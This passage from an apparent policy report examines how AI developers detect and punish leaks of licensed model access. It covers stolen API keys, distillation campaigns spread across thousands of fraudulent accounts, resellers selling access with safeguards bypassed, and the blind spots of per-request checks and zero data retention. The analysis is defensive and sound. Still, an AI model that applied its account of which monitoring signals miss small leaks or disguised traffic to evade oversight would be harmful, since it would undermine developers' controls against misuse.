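A tester at Larkfield, the hypothetical penetration-testing firm, might take private payment to attack a website. This would look to Anthropic like the tester's ordinary work. Larkfield could discover it by checking the session against its client list, if it keeps records and someone reviews them.

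A firm that has suffered theft or has a rogue employee usually wants to find the culprit, so the developer can ask for its help. A firm that resells access will hide the evidence. A careless firm can help only by admitting that it broke the terms. If the developer punishes confessed carelessness as heavily as resale, careless firms will keep quiet and the developer will find out about fewer leaks.

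The Mythos leak most resembles the work of a rogue employee, although the person worked for a supplier. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* reports that the worker got in and then gave others access to the model. To prevent this, Anthropic would have needed to apply the same controls to its contractors as to its customers, since vetting the Glasswing partners more strictly wouldn't have stopped a supplier's worker.

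### Logs, credentials and devices

A developer can check each request as it arrives and then discard it, or keep a record and look for patterns later. Anthropic argues that stored records expose attacks spread over several accounts and help it notice abnormal behaviour. The developer needs to know how a customer normally behaves before it can tell that someone else is using the customer's account.

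The September threat report describes a case in which criminals linked to ShinyHunters, an extortion group, stole one company's AI keys from its software suppliers and used one of them for about three weeks to attack other organisations. A 30-day record would cover that whole period, but if requests were checked individually, each would look like a paying customer asking for technical help.

Short-lived credentials limit the damage even if nobody notices the theft. A seven-day key would have cut those three weeks to one at most. This protection fails if the thief controls the system that issues the credentials. In another case in the report, intruders went from one stolen developer token to full control of a company's cloud systems in roughly three hours, and could probably then have issued new credentials at will.

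Device and seat controls stop an outsider who buys access from signing in on their own laptop. They do much less to stop an approved employee from typing in an outsider's requests and sending back the answers, because the developer still sees an approved user on an approved device and the seat count doesn't change.

### Patterns across accounts

Anthropic published its largest early test of pattern monitoring in February 2026. It attributed more than 16 million exchanges with Claude to three Chinese developers that were allegedly distilling the model: about 150,000 to DeepSeek, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 13 million to MiniMax.

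The developers had spread the work over about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, an average of just under 700 exchanges each. A busy programmer could easily send that many, so a per-account usage limit would have caught few of the accounts. One relay network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copying with unrelated customers' requests.

Anthropic looked for features that the accounts shared. DeepSeek's accounts had common payment methods and synchronised traffic, and many of the campaigns' prompts were nearly identical. Request metadata led Anthropic to particular DeepSeek researchers and matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, it saw MiniMax redirect nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

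Anthropic said it was highly confident in these attributions, and other companies had seen some of the same activity. But Anthropic did not publish the underlying records or an estimate of how many accounts it had wrongly included.

The US government endorsed the general accusation on 23 April. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote in a memo known as NSTM-4 that entities mainly based in China were running "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models. Asia Times quotes his reference to "tens of thousands of proxy accounts". He said the administration would share information with AI companies, develop best practices with them and explore ways to hold foreign actors accountable.

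The memo did little to settle how strong the evidence was. Just Security's analysis of it, *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, says the public debate still relies on disclosures by the companies whose models were copied. In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI issued a more specific joint advisory. It names six Chinese companies and the models they allegedly copied, and alleges that Moonshot used answers from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model. China rejects the accusations.

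The copying continued after it was exposed. Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) reports that Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges to Alibaba between May and July, about nine times its February total for all three companies. Some of the increase could reflect better detection. At its peak, the Alibaba campaign sent nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, an average of roughly one per account every 100 seconds around the clock. Accounts that busy should be easy to spot, so the campaign's length suggests that Anthropic had more trouble stopping it than detecting it, unless it let the campaign run to gather evidence.

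DeepSeek and Moonshot also allegedly switched to passing their own customers' live conversations to Claude and training on the replies. Because these requests come from real people with ordinary questions, they don't show the repetitive prompting that Anthropic had used to identify the two companies.

The copiers were excluded users, so their behaviour isn't evidence about licensees. Still, Anthropic reported that fraudsters most often set up accounts through its programmes for education, security research and start-ups, and it tightened the checks on all three. A security research programme resembles licensing, so some people probably apply for licences to misuse the access.

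The patterns that reveal mass copying are also less useful against a small leak. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists the agencies' warning signs, which include use without idle periods, new subscriptions that immediately hit their limits, and individual subscriptions with as much traffic as a whole company. A licensee who lends one login to a friend would show none of these signs.

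### Reports from other companies

Copiers use several suppliers at once, so each supplier sees only part of the activity. Cloud companies such as Amazon resell Claude and may hold payment or network details that Anthropic lacks. The agencies therefore want model developers, cloud companies and resellers to compare what they see.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google can exchange information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. But they shared little about distillation because they weren't sure what competition law allowed, according to an April Bloomberg report cited by Just Security. The Law Reform Institute, a policy group, has asked US regulators for guidance like their 2014 statement that antitrust law shouldn't obstruct the sharing of cybersecurity information.

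A firm that loses its licence from Anthropic can apply to OpenAI for another. Guidance on sharing technical signs of fraud might not solve this problem, because competitors who agree to refuse the same customers run a greater legal risk than competitors who warn each other about a stolen key.

### Audits and test purchases

An auditor can examine things the developer can't see from its own servers. At Larkfield, an auditor could match a sample of sessions to client contracts, check that each login belongs to a current employee and ask for proof of background checks. Such checks are one of the few ways to find a rogue employee. But a dishonest firm can prepare for a visit. In one of the chip cases, prosecutors allege that smugglers showed inspectors replica servers. Audits also take up staff time, which is a greater burden for a nine-person firm than for a bank.

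Investigators could also start from the seller, using the fingerprinting technique from the CISPA study of shadow APIs. The technique would be less informative about a seller who claims to offer licensed access, because Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 share an underlying model and should give similar answers to ordinary questions. To tell them apart, the investigator would have to send a request that only the licensed version will fulfil.

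A developer can investigate further than an outside researcher because it can search its own records. It can buy access from an unauthorised seller, send the model an unusual phrase and search the records for that phrase. A match shows which account the seller is using, but the developer still has to find out whether the account's owner or a thief sold the access.

In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) rated 20 ways to monitor, verify and enforce rules while a model is in use. Major providers already run the basic technology for 15 of them, but Ansari found that these are ready only if the organisation running the model cooperates and its users have low or medium skill. Ansari rated none of the 20 adequate against an organisation with a state's resources. The ratings are one person's judgement. A second rater checked seven of them and gave the same score for five.

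Tom's Hardware reports that saved conversations are sold. A developer could not detect these sales even by monitoring every licensed account perfectly, because it would see only the original, permitted use.

### What zero data retention hides

Under zero data retention, the developer keeps neither the prompt nor the answer after processing a request. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) acknowledges that the company's existing checks for zero-retention customers evaluate each interaction separately, although some serious risks become visible only across several interactions.

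Without stored content, the monitor also can't review past use. If Larkfield discovers in June that someone stole a key in May, the developer can't tell it which clients' flaws the thief asked about. A test purchase may also fail, because the developer has no records to search for the phrase. Billing data might still show that an account was unusually busy.

OpenAI and Anthropic are both trying to recover some of this without reading customers' data. With Private Safety Processing, OpenAI learns only the type and severity of a problem, and the customer gets the full alert. Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards also sends alerts to the customer, and Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that the customer then has to find the staff to deal with them.

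These systems should work well against theft and reasonably well against rogue employees, because the firm receiving the alert wants to stop the problem. They are a poor defence against a firm that resells its access. OpenAI's version handles that case better, because OpenAI gets its own signal and can use it to decide whether to act.

Developers don't have to offer zero retention to everyone. OpenAI reserves the right to make particular models ineligible for it. A developer could reasonably insist on keeping 30 days of records from a new firm licensed to write exploits.

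### Narrowing access

The mildest response is to restrict a licensee's access without ending it. A developer could move a licensee from exploit writing to purely defensive work while investigating. That would suit careless firms well, but no developer seems to have published an example of doing it to a licensee.

Developers have narrowed access for other users. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that in October, to make distillation harder, Anthropic stopped users from editing the earlier part of a conversation, which some had done to extract Claude's reasoning. The following month, The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* reported that Chinese developers were in serious difficulty as American companies and the government clamped down on their methods. So the supply may not have fully recovered this time, but the rule on rented chips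 came out in the same month, and it is too early to separate the effects.

The agencies' advisory goes further and recommends secretly changing the answers that suspected copiers receive. A developer can show less of the model's reasoning or send the requests to a weaker model. This has an advantage over a ban because a copier who doesn't notice has no reason to open new accounts and may train on poor data.

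Secretly switching a suspected licensee to a weaker model would be a bad response. If the suspicion is wrong, Larkfield might tell a hospital that a flaw is fixed because the weaker model failed to find it. The advisory also warns that copiers run quality checks to detect such countermeasures. An honest firm probably doesn't run these checks, so it might take longer than a guilty one to notice the switch.

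### Suspension

Suspension works best against theft, because the developer can protect the real customer almost immediately by cancelling the stolen key and issuing a new one. Cutting off the thief's supply of keys is harder. One ShinyHunters operator downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for keys and passwords that programmers had left inside. Someone with a collection like that can quickly replace a cancelled key. Jet Night, the seller of stolen access, evidently came back after at least some of its outages.

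Large copiers lose even less from a suspension. The agencies report that their systems automatically switch to another route when a supplier blocks one.

The developer can disrupt an honest licensee less by suspending only the suspicious login, so that the other testers keep their access. That is harder if the whole firm is under suspicion, but the developer can presumably tell a firm that resells access to explain itself within a day or two.

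### Removal

Anthropic and other developers have closed many fraudulent ordinary accounts, with little lasting effect on supply. In February, Anthropic described how a new account replaces each banned one, and Qian reports that suppliers can set up a new relay within hours. Qian also describes agents who recruit people in lower-income countries to pass identity checks in person, so those checks don't fully solve the problem.

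Licensed accounts should be much harder to replace. If Anthropic removed Larkfield from Red Team Access, the owners would have to meet the entry requirements again with a new company and hope that nobody recognised them. Removal is therefore a more serious threat to a licensee than to a relay, provided the developer keeps the entry checks strict. This is an inference, because neither Anthropic nor OpenAI seems to have published a case in which it removed a licensee and then tracked whether the buyers found another source.

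### Lawsuits, prosecution and sanctions

A developer can sue a licensee for breach of contract. A lawsuit can force the licensee to hand over records that the developer couldn't otherwise see, but it is slow and may cost more than a small firm can pay. In the best-known civil case, Microsoft sued a group in December 2024, accusing it of stealing customers' keys to the Azure OpenAI Service and selling access with the safeguards bypassed. A court let Microsoft seize a website that the group relied on. The wider trade continued, and Jet Night was selling stolen access in 2026.

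Prosecutors have mostly pursued people who stole technology or smuggled chips. In 2024, the Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer for stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026). Such a prosecution may deter other employees, but it can't undo the copying that has already happened. Chip smuggling also continued after the first guilty pleas.

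Most of the companies accused of distillation are in China, where American courts have little reach, so US officials have considered sanctions. A bill that a House committee advanced in April would require a public list of the companies responsible and let the president freeze their assets. In September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions and trade blacklisting "will be on the table", according to CNN's *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out ‘industrial-scale’ theft*. As of mid-October, Zhou reports, the government hadn't blacklisted any company for distillation.

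Just Security argues that making the sanctions optional is useful because the government can offer to hold off if a company stops. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* calls for more specific ways to hold companies accountable and for policies that address the link between distillation and access to advanced chips. If the government keeps threatening sanctions without imposing them, the threat will probably lose its force. But imposing them would burden American cloud companies, which would have to screen customers for links to the listed firms, and American businesses that have built products on Chinese open-weight models.

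### Rewards for informants

Some leaks are visible only to the leaker's colleagues. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices financial markets, deals with a similar problem by paying informants 10% to 30% of the money it collects when their information leads to penalties of more than $1 million. AI developers don't appear to offer anything similar for reports of leaked licences, so there is no evidence of how a reward would affect the number of reports.

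Rewards for reporting leaks seem worth trying. Larkfield's testers would probably notice a colleague's private jobs long before Anthropic did. If rewards raised the monthly chance of detection from 5% to 10%, they would halve the penalty needed to deter a given leak. The Discord group showed Mythos to a reporter, which suggests that people who know about a leak will sometimes talk about it. A reward might have persuaded one of them to tell Anthropic first.

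Rewards also attract false reports from competitors or employees with a grudge. Someone could also lend out a login and then report it to collect the reward. A developer should pay only for information it can check, such as an account name that matches its own records, and shouldn't pay the person who caused the leak.

### False accusations

Even fairly accurate monitoring will accuse mostly honest firms if leaks are rare. Suppose a developer has 2,000 licensees and 20 of them leak access in a year. Its software flags 90% of the leakers and wrongly flags 3% of the others:

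- leakers flagged: 20 × 0.90 = 18
- honest firms flagged: 1,980 × 0.03 ≈ 59

Only 18 of the 77 flagged firms, or 23%, are leakers. If the developer automatically removed every flagged firm, it would remove about three honest firms for each leaker. If it removed only those that also showed a second, independent sign with the same accuracy, it would remove about 16 leakers and two honest firms.

The second sign has to be independent of the first, and many aren't. If Larkfield opened an office in Manila, its use would spread over more of the day and its logins would come from a new country, so one innocent change would produce both signs. Use around the clock can also come from incident-response teams that work through the night or AI agents that run without a break. A tester who starts a big job may reach a new account's limits on the first day.

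The figures support a graduated approach. One warning could justify asking the firm about it, and strong evidence of theft could justify cancelling a key at once, since a customer whose key is cancelled by mistake loses only a few minutes. Permanent removal should require several kinds of evidence and a person to review them. The developer should also tell the firm what it thinks happened, because Larkfield can't explain its Manila office unless it knows the logins caused the problem.

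Appeals are harder for customers who chose zero data retention. OpenAI lets them investigate alerts in their own systems and share relevant records to contest a decision. A firm with a good explanation may therefore have to choose between losing its access and showing OpenAI client data it had promised to keep private. An independent reviewer under a duty of confidentiality could examine the records and report only whether the work was authorised.

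## Measuring the licensed share, with evidence from other licensed markets

OpenAI's 2,000 or so Daybreak approvals and the 24,000 fraudulent accounts that Anthropic linked to Chinese developers tell us little about whether licensing works, because neither number includes everyone who gets the same capability elsewhere. A better measure is the *licensed share*, the part of all use that goes through the sanctioned channel:

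licensed share = licensed use ÷ (licensed use + use from other sources)

Gambling regulators call this the channelisation rate and have been estimating it for years. No AI developer or government appears to publish one.

### Why counting licensees can mislead

Suppose a developer licenses a model for writing exploits and somehow knows about every exploit that anyone writes with AI. The figures here are invented.

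| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Licensees | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Exploits from the licensed model | 100,000 | 200,000 |
| Exploits from unauthorised supply | 25,000 | 100,000 |
| Licensed share | 80% | 67% |

The developer could truthfully announce that its programme had doubled in size even if unauthorised use had quadrupled over the same period. Counting banned accounts wouldn't help either, because that number rises when fraud increases, when detection improves, or when one seller opens a new account after every ban.

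The share also needs to be split between licensees and excluded users. Suppose licensees got 2,000 of the unauthorised exploits in the first year and 4,000 in the second. Their licensed share is then 98% in both years (100,000 ÷ 102,000, then 200,000 ÷ 204,000). Almost all of the fall in the overall share comes from excluded users, so approving more applicants might reverse it, but auditing licensees more strictly would do little.

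Whoever measures the licensed share also has to decide whether to include the use of open-weight models in the total. If people wrote another 100,000 exploits with open-weight models in the second year, the share would be 50% with them and 67% without. Both figures are useful if the publisher labels them clearly. A student who buys cheap Claude access from a relay to write essays shouldn't count at all, because writing essays isn't a restricted capability.

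### Online gambling in Sweden

Sweden re-regulated its gambling market in 2019. The target was for 90% of spending to go to licensed operators, according to SBC News' *Swedish inspectorate views casino as weakest link of channelisation* (2025). *Kanaliseringsgrad på den svenska spelmarknaden 2025* (2026), a report by the Swedish gambling regulator, Spelinspektionen, puts the share at 84% in 2025, down from 86% in 2023. Before 2019, the share was well below 50%.

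The 84% is an average of two estimates, 89% from a survey and 78% from internet traffic. In the survey, gamblers say where they last played and how much they staked. Many can't reliably say whether the site was licensed, since only about 30% of people in Spelinspektionen's *Allmänheten om spel 2025* (2026) could tell whether a gambling company had a Swedish licence. The regulator therefore asks for the name of the site and corrects obvious mistakes. The survey also includes very few people who played on unlicensed sites, so one large bet can shift the result.

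To estimate traffic, the regulator identified 2,186 unlicensed websites. Licensed sites got 73% of visits, but this count misses apps, which bring in 38% of licensed companies' revenue. Converting visits into revenue raises the licensed share to 78%, assuming a visit to an unlicensed site brings in as much money as a visit to a licensed one.

The estimated licensed share depends heavily on how much money an unlicensed visit is assumed to bring in. ATG, a licensed betting company that publishes its own estimates, assumes that an unlicensed visit brings in 10 to 20 times as much as a licensed one. Applying the lower of those multiples to the regulator's count of visits would cut the licensed share from 73% to 21%. Spelinspektionen's *Channelling level on the Swedish gambling market in 2024* (2025) finds no support for ATG's assumption. It also criticises an industry association's survey for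 counting everyone who answered "I don't know" as an unlicensed player. Leaving those people out raises many of the association's estimates of the licensed share by around ten percentage points.

SoloAzar's *Gambling Authority's latest report highlights ongoing channelization issues in Sweden* reports that the research firm H2 Gambling Capital cut its estimate of Sweden's licensed share from 91% to 72%. Given a revision that large, the one-point fall in Sweden between 2024 and 2025 is far too small to be evidence that anything got worse.

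Much of the rise since 2019 may not have required gamblers to change their habits. One aim of the new law was to bring unlicensed companies that already served Swedes under state control. When such a company gets a licence, its customers move into the licensed channel without doing anything. An AI developer could do something similar by authorising a reputable relay or selling in a country it currently excludes.

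Among people who still play outside the licensed market, the most common specific reason is that they are or were on Spelpaus, a register that blocks people from licensed gambling, usually at their own request. Others mention better odds or games that licensed sites don't offer. Only 53 people answered this question, and seven of them (13%) mentioned Spelpaus. Those seven could not have switched to licensed sites while they were blocked, however much the sites improved.

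The licensed share is also higher for betting (96%) than for online casino games (81%). Unlicensed competition is concentrated in casino games, and only six of the 2,186 sites offer betting alone. Under an AI regime, the share would probably vary in a similar way, from high for tasks that only the newest model can do to low for tasks that any downloadable model can do.

### Limits and taxes in the Netherlands

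The Dutch figures differ even more, depending on whether one counts people or money. Kansspelautoriteit's *Monitoringsrapportage online kansspelen* (2026), from the Dutch regulator, estimates that in an average month of late 2025:

- 480,000 people played only at legal sites
- 20,000 played at both legal and illegal sites
- 30,000 played only at illegal sites.

The licensed share of players is 95% if people who used both legal and illegal sites count as licensed, and 91% if they don't. But legal sites took only 53% of the money players lost.

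Both estimates could be right if players on illegal sites lose far more than players on legal ones. Legal sites took about €100 million a month, so if that was 53% of the market, illegal sites took about €89 million. That is roughly €1,800 per player on illegal sites, compared with €200 on legal ones. Some heavy gamblers lose that much, but such a high average is also a reason to doubt the estimates. The player figures come from software on the devices of a panel with only about 300 online gamblers, of whom perhaps 30 used illegal sites.

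The money figure relies on Google searches for gambling sites. Searches for three illegal operators rose so implausibly that the regulator suspects manipulation and removed all three from the calculation.

For AI, the licensed share of users could differ even more from the licensed share of traffic. The copying campaign that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba used a few thousand very busy accounts, which would barely affect the share of users but could largely determine the share of traffic.

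The Netherlands has also made licensed gambling less attractive. In October 2024 it introduced net deposit limits of €700 a month, or €300 for people under 24, which players can exceed only if they show that they can afford it. It then raised the gambling tax from 30.5% to 34.2% in January 2025 and to 37.8% a year later. Operators can respond to a higher tax by paying out less in prizes, which could send players to illegal sites.

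Legal revenue fell sharply after the limits took effect. The average loss per legal player fell from €160 a month in early 2024 to €124 in late 2025, so the limits seem to have done much of what the government wanted. But players also used more legal sites, an average of 3.2 in late 2025, up from 2.8 a year earlier. The regulator thinks some were getting round the limits, which apply to each account separately.

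Those players never left the licensed channel. The licensed share can be 100% even when evasion of the licence's terms is widespread, so a regulator has to measure the two separately. An AI licensee could also evade the terms without leaving the licensed channel, by splitting a suspicious project between Anthropic and OpenAI so that each company sees only half of it.

It isn't clear whether the taxes drove players away. Kansspelautoriteit's *Monitor effecten verhoging kansspelbelasting* (2026), written with the Dutch finance ministry, says the effect of the taxes can't be separated from that of the limits and other changes. The licensed share was already falling before the first increase. But the government did miss its revenue target, getting about €2 million extra in 2025 instead of the €108 million it had hoped for.

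But Nieuws.nl's *Aantal gokaccounts groeit, mogelijk door WK voetbal en inzetgrens* reports that legal sites' share of losses rose to 59% in the first half of 2026, from a revised 54%, even though the tax had just risen again. The football World Cup probably helped by increasing legal betting. Over the same six months, the number of legal accounts rose by 100,000 while the number of players stayed about the same, so using accounts to track the market would have shown growth that hadn't happened.

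Gambling is a poor guide to how much unlicensed AI use a country can tolerate. Most of the harm from illegal gambling falls on gamblers and their families and grows roughly with the amount they play, so a country can tolerate 16% of spending outside the licensed system. But a single diverted exploit could shut down a hospital, so serious harm is possible even if licensed users wrote 99% of exploits.

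### Cannabis in Canada

Canada legalised cannabis sales to adults in October 2018, partly to displace illegal dealers. Health Canada's *Canadian Cannabis Survey 2024* is part of an annual series that the government uses to evaluate the law. The Marijuana Herald's *2024 Canadian Cannabis Survey Highlights Shifts in Use, Attitudes, and Access* (2024) reports that 72% of users got their cannabis from legal sources in 2024, up from 37% in 2019. The share who named an illegal source fell from 16% to 3%.

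The other 25% in 2024 presumably relied on friends, home-grown plants and similar sources. Excluding them gives a licensed share of 96% (72 ÷ 75) in 2024, compared with 70% in 2019. The legal market clearly grew on either measure, but a reader who saw only the 72% would think much work remained, while one who saw only the 96% would think it was almost finished.

In another survey, the International Cannabis Policy Study, consumers said that 78% of the cannabis they had obtained in the past year came from legal sources, according to Business of Cannabis' *Overwhelming Majority (80%) of Canadian Cannabis Now Sourced from Legal Distributors*. This share of the quantity is close to the share of people who bought legally, so Canada doesn't seem to have the Dutch problem of a small group accounting for much of the illegal trade. However, all of these surveys depend on people telling the truth about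 where they bought a drug, and some customers may mistake illegal online shops for legal ones.

Grow Up Conference's *Survey Finds 7 in 10 Canadians Buy Cannabis from Legal Sources* reports the reasons adults under 45 gave Statistics Canada for buying legally. Product safety came first at 38%, while almost 17% cited convenience and nearly 13% wanted to follow the law. If those answers are honest, product safety influenced more buyers than respect for the law did.

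Price probably mattered too, but asking people why they buy legally is a poor way to find out how much, because it leaves out those who stay with a dealer for the lower price. Measuring the effect of price would require comparing places or periods where the gap between legal and illegal prices differed but other conditions were similar.

The importance of safety to cannabis users is encouraging for AI developers. A cannabis user can't easily test for contamination, and a relay customer can't easily tell whether the seller has swapped the model. In both markets, the official supplier can give customers a good reason to believe the label, which an anonymous seller can't.

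But Canada's law is closer to a public release than to a licence for vetted users. Any adult can buy from a shop without proving a profession or waiting two weeks for approval. The main people excluded are those below the legal age. Use among 16- to 19-year-olds held steady at 41%, so legal sales to adults don't seem to have cut off supply to those too young to buy legally.

Canada's legal shops also had years to win customers over. They had been open for only about a year in 2019, and the legal share took five more years to nearly double. An AI model may be out of date within months, so a developer that needs five years to win users over will be competing with several generations of free alternatives. Leaks can also spread further than diverted cannabis, because a licensee can send the same exploit to a thousand people at no cost, while a dealer can sell a kilogram only once.

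### Nuclear fuel

Most nuclear power stations run on low-enriched uranium. The plants that produce it can also make uranium for weapons, so governments worried about the spread of nuclear weapons would like other countries to buy fuel rather than enrich uranium themselves. A country that depends on foreign fuel risks losing its electricity in a political dispute, which gives it a reason to enrich. Supply guarantees are meant to weaken that reason.

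The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, owns a fuel bank in Kazakhstan. Jawerth's *Fully Stocked and Operational* describes it as a last resort for a country that has lost its supply through exceptional circumstances and can't buy fuel any other way. The Times of Central Asia reports that the IAEA's board approved the bank in December 2010 and that donors contributed $150 million, enough for about 20 years. The bank opened nine years later with 90 tonnes of fuel.

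A buyer must have a comprehensive safeguards agreement, under which IAEA inspectors check that nuclear material isn't going into weapons, but it doesn't have to give up enrichment. The IAEA describes the bank as consistent with its members' rights to develop and produce nuclear energy. It also lists several other guarantees, including a Russian reserve at Angarsk, an American reserve and a British-led assurance that commercial enrichment contracts won't be interrupted.

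Countries didn't give up enrichment in return for access to the bank, because nobody required them to. Some may have decided against building a plant partly because the guarantees existed, but that would be difficult to prove. The guarantees didn't persuade Iran, which in May 2026 held uranium enriched close to weapons grade, according to Dawn's *Kazakhstan open to taking Iran’s uranium stockpile, IAEA chief tells FT* (2026).

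The Astana Times' *IAEA Low-Enriched Uranium Bank Stores 90 Tons of Nuclear Fuel* reports that, according to the plant that hosts the bank, no country had requested fuel since it opened. This could be a good sign, since the bank is meant as insurance and the ordinary market has evidently kept reactors running. But it also means there is no record of a country relying on the guarantee in a crisis.

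Security of supply also concerns AI customers, especially foreign ones. The bank in Frankfurt that could lose Claude because of a letter from Washington has much the same worry as a country that imports reactor fuel. A stockpile wouldn't help the bank much, because a model kept in reserve would soon fall behind, while stored uranium stays useful for many years. A promise not to interrupt existing contracts, like the British scheme, would suit AI better. The US government could, for instance, guarantee approved foreign licensees 90 days' notice before cutting them off, except in an emergency. That would remove one argument for other countries to build their own models, though it wouldn't stop them from doing so.

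Inspections carry over less well to AI. Uranium enrichment takes a large, expensive plant where inspectors can measure how much uranium goes in and comes out. Anyone who obtains a model's weights can copy them almost for free, and the original owner still has its copy.

A small amount of missing uranium could be enough for a bomb, so nuclear inspectors don't judge their work by the percentage that stays in civilian use. The same reasoning applies to the most dangerous AI capabilities. A licensed share of 99.9% could still allow a disaster if the capability were designing a pathogen, while 95% might be an excellent result for ordinary penetration testing.

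### What an AI regime could publish

A developer can work out licensed use from its own records. Estimating unlicensed use is harder and may need to begin with the number of unauthorised sellers.

One method is to have two teams search for sellers independently. Suppose the first finds 60 sellers and the second finds 50, with 30 on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's sellers, so it probably found about half of all sellers, or 50 out of 100. This estimate tends to be too low, because both teams are likely to find the popular sellers and miss the private ones. The teams would then have to estimate how much each seller supplies, which will usually involve guesswork, since few sellers accidentally expose their customer numbers as Poison Claude did.

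The result should be a range, like Sweden's 78% to 89%. Five simpler indicators would help people to interpret it.

**Test purchases** show what an outsider can buy. Dutch inspectors use a version of this method. In early 2026, they found games from one supplier, Endorphina, on at least 28 unlicensed websites (Johnson, *KSA Says Endorphina Must End Partnerships with Offshore Gambling Sites*). Endorphina replied that there was no evidence it had supplied illegal sites intentionally. An AI developer would face the same dispute if a licensee's access turned up on a relay.

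An AI regime could publish the percentage of test purchases that delivered the restricted capability. The testers should pick sellers at random from the longest list they can compile, unlike the CISPA audit, which tested three popular services. Even a random sample will miss sellers who deal only with people they know, and those sellers may be the most likely to have real licensed access. The percentage also doesn't measure volume, since a seller with one customer counts as much as one with a thousand.

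**The price gap** is the difference between what a licensee pays and what an unauthorised seller charges for the same thing. The licensee's side should include the burden of applying and dealing with blocked requests, as well as the fee. Advertised prices can mislead when sellers don't deliver what they promise. Changes in the gap are also hard to interpret because either scarcer supply or stronger demand can raise the unauthorised price, as with smuggled chips.

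**Surveys** can find out why people leave the channel, which no amount of traffic data can do. Licensees, however, have an obvious reason to lie to a developer that could revoke their access. An independent body could reduce the problem by having each person toss a coin in private. Anyone who gets heads answers "yes", and anyone who gets tails answers truthfully whether they have used unauthorised supply in the past year. A "yes" then incriminates nobody. Half the group will say "yes" because of the coin, so if 55% do, about 10% of those who got tails were admitting to it:

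(0.55 − 0.50) ÷ 0.50 = 10%

This privacy makes the estimate less precise. With 1,000 respondents, the true figure could easily be anywhere from 4% to 16%, and the estimate will be further off if some people ignore the coin and say "no". The survey should also go to the staff who use the model, since managers may not know what their testers buy privately.

A separate survey should ask refused applicants whether they gave up, switched to an open-weight model or bought access from someone else. Those who bought access may be less willing to reply, particularly if they hope to reapply. People who never applied, such as researchers in unsupported countries, won't be on the developer's list of applicants, even though they probably make up most of the excluded users.

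**Approval times** are easy to publish and easy to make look good. Suppose 80 of 100 applicants get an answer in two days and the other 20 are still waiting after a month. The average for completed applications is still two days. A developer can lower that average by quickly rejecting difficult cases, or by starting the clock only when it considers an application complete. It should also report how many people have been waiting for more than a month, and how many applicants were approved, were rejected or dropped out. Anthropic publishes target times for two of its tiers, which helps applicants but doesn't show how long approval actually takes.

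**Confirmed diversions** are the most direct evidence about licensees, but perhaps the easiest to misread, because the count also depends on how closely the developer monitors them. Better monitoring will make diversion appear to grow, and a developer that stops looking will soon report none. Random audits would give a fairer picture. If auditors check 100 randomly chosen licensees and find no diversion, the true rate could still be as high as 3%, or 60 firms out of 2,000, and higher if some firms fool the auditors.

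For each case, the developer should also say who caused the leak, how long it lasted and who discovered it. In a simple count, the Mythos leak would be one diversion, the same as a licensee lending a colleague a password for an afternoon.
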